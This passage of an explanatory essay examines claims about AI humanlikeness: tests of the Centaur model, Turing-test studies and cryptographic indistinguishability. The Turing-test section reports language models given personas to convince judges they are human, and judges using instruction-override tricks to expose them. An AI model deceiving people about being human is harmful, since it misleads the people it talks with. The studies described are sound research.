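| Two-armed bandit | 2 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
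| Drifting four-armed bandit | 4 | 1.39 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Odd one out | 3 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 1.14 | 0.83 |
| Gardening | 2 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Horizon task | 2 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

In a bandit task, named after slot machines, people choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs they have to discover. In the gardening task, they accept or reject trees while learning which kinds grow well. The horizon task is a bandit task with two options in which people know whether they have one or six free choices left.

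Log loss also puts a lower bound on how often Centaur makes the same choice as the participant. If Centaur picks each option with the probability it assigns to that option, it matches the participant at least e^(−loss) of the time, because an average of probabilities is never smaller than e raised to the average of their logarithms. An overall loss of 0.44 therefore means a match rate of at least 64%. The rate is at least 49% on the four-armed bandit, compared with 25% for guessing, and at least 44% on the odd-one-out task, compared with 33% for guessing.

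This way of counting is stricter than the 2024 definition, which accepts any behaviour that people may show in a situation. In a two-armed bandit, people may press either key. If those keys are the only possible behaviours, every behaviour is humanlike, which the definition does not allow. If the possible behaviours instead include every string a computer could print, chance is close to zero and Centaur still scores at least 64%.

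Llama, which was not trained on Psych-101, beats chance on four of the five tasks in the table, so beating chance is not a demanding test. Binz and colleagues therefore judge Centaur mainly against rival models, though some of these are weak. The cognitive model for the gardening task, for example, has a worse log loss than a coin toss, although it may still favour the right option more often than not, because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Binz and colleagues write that Centaur beats the cognitive models in all but one experiment, but the preprint's table contains two exceptions, the horizon task and a test of grammar.

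Binz and colleagues also compare Centaur with a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could achieve given that people do not always respond to the same question in the same way. They could estimate it for two experiments, and Centaur exceeded it in both because it was given a participant's earlier choices, which the estimate ignores. When Centaur predicted each choice without them, it reached only about half the ceiling, roughly level with the cognitive models.

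### Experiments that were not in the training data

Predicting the choices of new participants in familiar experiments is a fairly easy test. Binz and colleagues also tried experiments that differed from anything in Psych-101. One changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets. Centaur's log loss was 0.51, against 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a cognitive model. Another was a bandit task with three options, while none of the bandit tasks in Centaur's training data had three. Centaur's log loss on this task was 0.42, against 0.62 for Llama, 0.98 for the cognitive model and 1.10 for guessing.

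The hardest case was logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of the training data. On questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), Centaur had a log loss of 1.65 and Llama 1.92, where lower is better. LSAT questions normally have five possible answers, and assigning equal probability to each gives a log loss of 1.61. If all the questions used had five, Centaur improved on Llama but did not beat chance by this measure.

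Some outside experts were impressed, including the cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack, who told The New York Times, for its article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, that Centaur was the first model to do all these types of tasks just as a human subject would. Others suspected that it was predicting the right choices for the wrong reasons, and altered the tests to find out.

### Altered instructions and reworded questions

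According to Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, much of Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. For example, if someone has pressed the same key ten times in a row, one can often predict the eleventh press without knowing what the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models even when its input contained no task. In other experiments, where they removed the record of earlier choices, it did worse than those models.

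Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur predicts people best and changed the input in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the account of what happened in each round.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.
- They deleted everything except the participant's key presses.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced with an order to output J. A model that obeyed that order would have stopped predicting the participants' choices. Centaur also beat the cognitive models on two tasks when only the key presses were left. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

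The evidence for this varies in strength. Deleting the instructions leaves plenty of information, because the account of each round in the gardening task still describes the tree, the choice and the points. Centaur beat the cognitive model on that task, but a coin toss would beat it too, so the result is weak evidence of a shortcut. Centaur's predictions were also significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original input, which shows that it did use the missing text. The order to output J is a better test of whether Centaur follows instructions, and it clearly did not respond as a cooperative participant would.

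None of this lowers Centaur's score under the better-than-chance standard. People tend to repeat their choices, and a program that exploits this habit gets full credit for every choice it predicts correctly.

Schröder and colleagues instead altered a few words in each of 30 short descriptions of good or bad conduct, so that the text stayed similar but the meaning changed. In one, a person closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in, and the altered version replaces the neighbour with a mosquito. They had 374 people rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The average human rating of the lift story rose from −2.36 to 1.22, while the average rating from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rose only from −3.47 to −3.28.

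Rewording the 30 descriptions shifted Centaur's ratings by 1.25 points on average, more than GPT-4o-mini's but less than people's, which shifted by 2.20. The correlation between Centaur's ratings and people's was 0.99 for the original versions and 0.61 for the altered ones. Llama's correlation for the altered versions was 0.64, so there is no sign that training on ten million human choices helped. Random ratings would have a correlation of about zero, so Centaur still did better than guessing on the altered versions, though much worse than on the originals.

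### Predicting the next choice and playing alone

Predicting someone's next choice can be much easier than behaving like that person over a whole experiment. Suppose a participant presses A for 55 rounds and then B for 45. A program that always predicts the participant will repeat their previous choice is right in 98 of the last 99 rounds. But if the program plays by itself, starting with A and repeating its own previous choice, it presses A in all 100 rounds.

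Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar problem with Centaur. They used a bandit task in which one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the rates swap after 50 rounds. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the choices of a simple learning model that stood in for a participant. When Centaur played alone, though, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed its choice. Llama behaved more like the learning model, even though its predictions were worse.

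On the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices ahead of them. Namazova and colleagues did not find this pattern when Centaur played alone. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people do and earned a similar number of points, averaging 54.12 compared with 52.78 for people. The two teams measured exploration differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

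Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. Participants must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. A model designed for this test beat Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at doing the task on its own. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people did.

The better-than-chance standard applies only to situations drawn from 𝒟, so in a bandit task the program always continues a history that some person produced. A program that plays alone soon reaches histories that result from its own choices and that people might never produce, and the standard does not cover what it does there.

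A program can also differ from people by outperforming them. Critics quoted in Science (2025) pointed out that Centaur can recall too many digits and respond faster than any human. If no person would give such responses, they count as failures under the standard. They lower the program's average, but it can still pass with many of them when the pass mark is low.

### Van Rooij and Guest on prediction

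In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*, 2026), van Rooij and Guest give a general answer to results like Centaur's. They argue that predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it, and use tide tables as an example, as Guest has also done in public. In a preprint, they also compare a neural network or language model to a compressed table that guesses the missing entries.

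Among critiques of Centaur, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines the inference from predicting people's choices to sharing the mechanisms behind them, and *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* distinguishes similar outputs from similar processes. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not it came from people. Namazova and colleagues' bandit task offers some support for this, since Centaur predicted choices generated by a computer model better than Llama did. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory of human cognition as the next step.

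These objections matter for psychology, but they do not support the claim that existing systems fail the standard, which tests only outputs. A tide table would easily pass the equivalent test for tides.

Van Rooij and Guest also argue that a task, such as choosing between two slot machines, is different from a capacity, such as decision-making, which people use in an unlimited variety of situations. A model could predict every choice in a laboratory and still be useless for someone deciding whether to emigrate. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) also denies that models such as Centaur have this generality.

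The journal version of van Rooij and Guest's paper rules out less than the preprint. According to the preprint, AI systems "cannot possibly approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable way". The journal version changes this to "cannot realistically approximate" and adds "domain-general" after "reliable", which leaves open that a system might reliably approximate human behaviour within a limited domain. Van Rooij and Guest had already granted in a preprint footnote that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". Van Rooij was less cautious in public, saying in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* that technology companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition.

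The narrower claim is much easier to defend, and the tests with new tasks and altered questions fit it well. But the better-than-chance standard does not require a program to be reliable or general. Suppose laboratory-style choices make up 1% of the situations people meet, and Centaur beats chance by ten percentage points in those and matches chance everywhere else. Its overall advantage is then 0.1 percentage points. If the required advantage is 1/n and n is a million, that is a thousand times the required amount. So anyone who accepts that a system can predict people on a few well-defined tasks may also have to accept that it meets the standard.

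### Why no experiment can settle the matter

Strictly speaking, Centaur's results do not prove that it meets the standard. Whether an advantage is non-negligible depends on how it changes as n grows without limit, but an experiment can measure it only at particular values of n. An advantage of ten percentage points at every size up to a million bits might shrink exponentially beyond that size. Likewise, a method that produced useless programs up to a million bits might produce excellent ones for all longer situations.

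Such a definition does not fit a single model well, because a model can read texts only up to some maximum length. The definition suits a training method that could keep producing larger models for longer situations. Researchers could measure how the advantage of such models changes as situations get longer, which would be informative but not conclusive. They would have to choose the situations carefully, because longer texts are not always harder. In a bandit task, for example, a long record of someone's choices may make the next choice easier to predict.

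The same limitation applies to the claim that existing systems fail. Van Rooij and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems behave differently from people, but no finite number of such tests could show that an advantage is negligible. Failure is hard to demonstrate even for a single value of n. If n is a million and the required advantage is 1/n, it takes roughly a trillion tests to distinguish a program that just passes from a random guesser. That is about 100,000 times the number of choices in Psych-101.

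## The Turing test: when judges do no better than chance

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as the "imitation game". In its standard form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then decides which is the person. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so the machine passes if judges do no better than 50%. The 2024 definition applies the chance standard to the program instead of the judge, and counts a program as approximately humanlike if it beats chance at matching people.

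The program that answers everything with "I don't know" passes by the first definition and fails badly by the second. It scored ten times the pass mark in the earlier example because people could give that reply in 1% of situations. Suppose a judge puts one randomly chosen question to this program and to a person. At least 99% of the time, the person says something else and the judge can tell which is the program. When both say "I don't know", the judge can guess at random and be right half the time. Overall, the judge is right at least 99.5% of the time.

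Even a program with a perfect score under the 2024 definition can be easy to catch. In the example where 70% of guests ask for coffee, 29% for tea and 1% for hot water, a program that always asks for hot water only gives a reply that some humans would give. But a judge who offers one drink to each respondent will identify it 99.5% of the time. The best possible judge is right 65% of the time against a program that always asks for coffee, and 50% of the time against one that chooses drinks in the same proportions as people.

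### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

Jones and Bergen (2026) report the most thorough recent version of the test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human respondent. The judge saw the conversations with the human and the machine side by side and had five minutes to decide which was the human. The median round lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

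Some of the language models received a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. The table shows how often judges thought each machine was the human.

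| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | All 1,023 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 22% |

ELIZA was included to show that the judges were paying attention. If they had guessed at random in every game, every machine would have scored about 50%, and passing would not have shown that a machine seemed human. ELIZA's 23% is high for such a crude program, but many of the judges who took it for the human did so because it did not match their idea of an AI system, including one who thought an AI would not be so rude.

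A score of 73% is a pass by the usual rule, but it also means that judges could tell GPT-4.5 and people apart. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right in 73% of those games. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so judges might regularly pick one real person over another. They think the test measures how well a respondent matches the judge's ideas about humans and machines.

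### Longer games and better judges

Van Rooij and colleagues expect results like these to fail under scrutiny. They write that the apparent likeness of AI systems to humans is "debunked when more rigorous tests are made", and that anyone who finds a system very humanlike has not tested it critically enough. Taken literally, the second claim would mean that every pass proves the test was weak. But researchers can make the tests harder and check whether the results hold up.

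Giving ordinary judges more time has made little difference. Jones and Bergen repeated their study with 205 new participants and games fixed at 15 minutes, which nearly tripled the number of messages. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in Finnish, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. The model received the same description of the game as the human players, then wrote its own role instructions. The researchers added only a rule that kept its answers about as long as the person's. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too uncertain to count.

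That result is weaker evidence of a pass than it looks. The 33 firm verdicts are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 67%. Although the games were long, judges asked an average of only five questions while also answering someone else's. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but verdicts based on language were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models.

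Jones and Bergen's judges did not often use the most effective methods. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges typed something bizarre or tried standard tricks for overriding a model's instructions, though they may simply have been more skilful in general.

Judges with relevant expertise have found more flaws in a model's answers. *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) reports a pilot study in which rock climbers questioned ChatGPT-4 about climbing. The model passed on several subjects but not on the bodily experience of climbing.

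People who know the person being imitated should be even harder to fool. For *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitates one of them, using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real author over the system in 13 games out of 20. When the system competed against a friend who was also imitating the author, judges chose the system in seven games out of ten. Both results are compatible with guessing. The players also had to discuss a set topic, partly to stop judges from identifying the author immediately by asking what they had given him or her for a birthday. The paper also describes earlier work in which methods for imitating a particular person were far better at fooling strangers than acquaintances.

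Jones and Bergen's own transcripts give the clearest sign that a pass depends on the judge. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave 557 pairs of these conversations to other judges, most of them AI systems. The original human judges were right in 54.6% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical traces of language models, in 89.4%. Against models with a persona, people were right only 39.9% of the time and Claude 59.0%, while GPTZero did about as well as it did against models without a persona.

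However, GPTZero was right just 59% of the time against ELIZA, which is not a language model, while Claude was right every time. Hager and colleagues also caution that the best AI judges are newer than the models they were judging and may have been trained on text from those models. People did better than AI at judging speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges were right about 73% of the time, while nine AI judges averaged 45%.

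This evidence supports part of what van Rooij and colleagues claim, because some systems that fool ordinary judges do not fool stronger ones. But a system that a detector catches 89% of the time can still easily meet the better-than-chance standard. GPTZero may detect slightly unusual word choices in replies that a person might have written, and the 2024 definition counts every one of those replies as humanlike.

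### Indistinguishable to every efficient judge

Cryptographers have a definition that does not depend on who happens to be judging. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. Applied to Dr. Ingenia's program A, it says that for every efficient judge J,

|Pr[J(s, b) = "human"] − Pr[J(s, A(s)) = "human"]| ≤ negl(n)

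Here s is a situation and b is what a person did in it. The left-hand side is the gap between how often J accepts the person's behaviour and how often it accepts the program's. The right-hand side is a negligible amount. This definition therefore requires the judge's advantage to be negligible, whereas the 2024 standard requires the program to have a non-negligible advantage over chance.

Because the formula uses the absolute value, a machine also fails if judges reliably pick it as the human over real people. GPT-4.5 with a persona would fail for this reason. No experiment can confirm that a machine passes, because the definition covers every efficient judge, including detectors that nobody has written yet.

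The word "efficient" matters because a judge with unlimited time can detect differences that an efficient judge cannot. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is an algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one that looks random. If it turns 128 bits into 1,000, it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A judge with unlimited time could try every seed and would almost never mistake a truly random string for one of the generator's outputs. At a billion billion seeds per second, trying every seed would take about ten trillion years. If the generator is secure, an efficient judge can do no better than guess at random.

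### What a learner can match

In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow examines what happens when a model trains on the output of such a generator. He considers models that, like language models, can efficiently calculate the probability they give to any string. A model that treats all 1,000-bit strings as equally likely has a log loss of 1,000 bits per string. If every seed gives a different output, using the true probabilities would lower this to 128 bits.

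Fortnow proves that no efficient model can get noticeably below 1,000. Suppose one did. For any string, one could then calculate how much more probability the model gives it than a uniform guess does. On truly random strings this gain, measured in bits, cannot be positive on average, because nothing predicts random strings better than a uniform guess. On the generator's outputs it would be positive on average. Calculating the gain would therefore be an efficient way of telling the two kinds of string apart, and a secure generator rules that out. This is the reasoning behind the result mentioned earlier, that any efficient model that does at least as well as a uniform guess must be almost identical to one. (The main version of the theorem also requires the model to give every string some minimum probability, as language models do.)

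A learner can do no better with this source than toss coins, and the result would satisfy every efficient judge. Fortnow sees this as a general strength of machine learning, in which models handle processes too complex for them by treating the outcomes as random.

His theorem also shows that the Turing test and the better-than-chance standard can give opposite results. Suppose that every reply people gave were a fresh output of the generator. The humanlike behaviours would then be its roughly 2¹²⁸ outputs.

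| Program | Humanlike replies | Best efficient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Always prints the same output of the generator | 100% | Catches it almost every time |
| Tosses a coin for each bit | Fewer than 1 in 10²⁶² | No better than guessing |
| Runs the generator with a new seed each time | 100% | No better than guessing |

The coin-tossing program scores exactly at chance level, so it fails the 2024 standard however small the required advantage. It passes the Turing test because no efficient judge can check whether a reply is humanlike. This case is artificial and strictly lies outside the 2024 problem, which keeps the length of behaviours fixed while n grows.

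In ordinary conversation, judges can usually recognise a reply that no person would give. Where they can, an indistinguishable program must also beat chance. Suppose a judge answers "human" whenever the reply is one that people might give. This judge accepts real people every time, but accepts a program that gives humanlike replies 60% of the time only 60% of the time, a gap of 40 percentage points. The program can therefore pass only if it gives humanlike replies nearly all the time.

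Fortnow's result also affects attempts to use secret codes to prove that human behaviour is unlearnable. A program without the key cannot predict the encrypted text, but it can print random bits, and a judge without the key will not notice the difference. The recipient, who has the key, would notice because the bits would decrypt to gibberish. As with the friends and strangers in Wellyanto and colleagues' work, the outcome depends on what the judge already knows.

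### Would the theorem survive the stricter definition?

It would on the all-distributions reading. Suppose a learner could produce an indistinguishable program for every efficiently sampleable source that has one within the size limit, and someone ran it on Perfect-vs-Chance. In the perfect case, some short program M predicts every label, so M is itself a solution because its labels are identical to the real ones.

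Fortnow's version of the definition allows judges to contain a limited amount of built-in information. One such judge contains M and answers "human" whenever a label agrees with M's prediction. If a learned program was right 50.1% of the time, this judge would answer "human" 49.9 percentage points less often for the program than for the human. The program has to be right almost always to be indistinguishable from the human. In the chance case, no program within the size limit can do noticeably better than 50%. The solver can therefore test the learned program's accuracy exactly as in the original proof, without finding M or the judge that contains it.

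Fortnow makes a similar point with a secret key, as in the earlier example of encrypted messages. A model containing the key would fit the data, but an efficient learner could not find that model without breaking the cipher.

Neither argument uses data from people, so Guerzhoy's objection that the theorem is not about human behaviour applies here too. The stricter definition does solve one problem for van Rooij and colleagues. On the human-distribution reading, a stock reply could meet their lowest pass marks, but under the stricter definition nobody knows a trivial way to satisfy every efficient judge. It is an open question whether a practical method could learn to do so from human data.

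The first premise of the paper's argument becomes much harder to defend if it also requires a humanlike program to escape every possible detector. Almost everyone would agree that such a program must do better than guessing, but far fewer would accept this further requirement. An engineer could reasonably call a program humanlike enough if it talked like a person for years, even if GPTZero could detect it from its choice of words.

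### Guerzhoy's expanded test

In his 2026 taxonomy of arguments for scepticism about language models, Guerzhoy suggests an intermediate definition of human-level language. A system would meet it if people could not tell its language from a human's in any context, including live conversation, even if the judges were experts checking its knowledge and reasoning. This is far stricter than a five-minute test with a stranger. But because the judges are human, a statistical trace that only software could detect would not count against the system.

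None of the studies above comes close to running this test. Jones and Bergen used lay judges, and they list expert judges, conversations of an hour or more, cash incentives and practice with feedback as things still to try. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, people will see it working before anyone can formally prove that it is human-level.

He adds that some sceptics would reject even this test, on the basis of what he calls "category error" arguments. These hold that human language is not a computational process at all, or that a system trained only on text cannot in principle learn what words mean. Someone who holds such a view would regard even a perfect imitation as only an imitation, however many experts it fooled. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thinking may be computation, so they do not argue this way.
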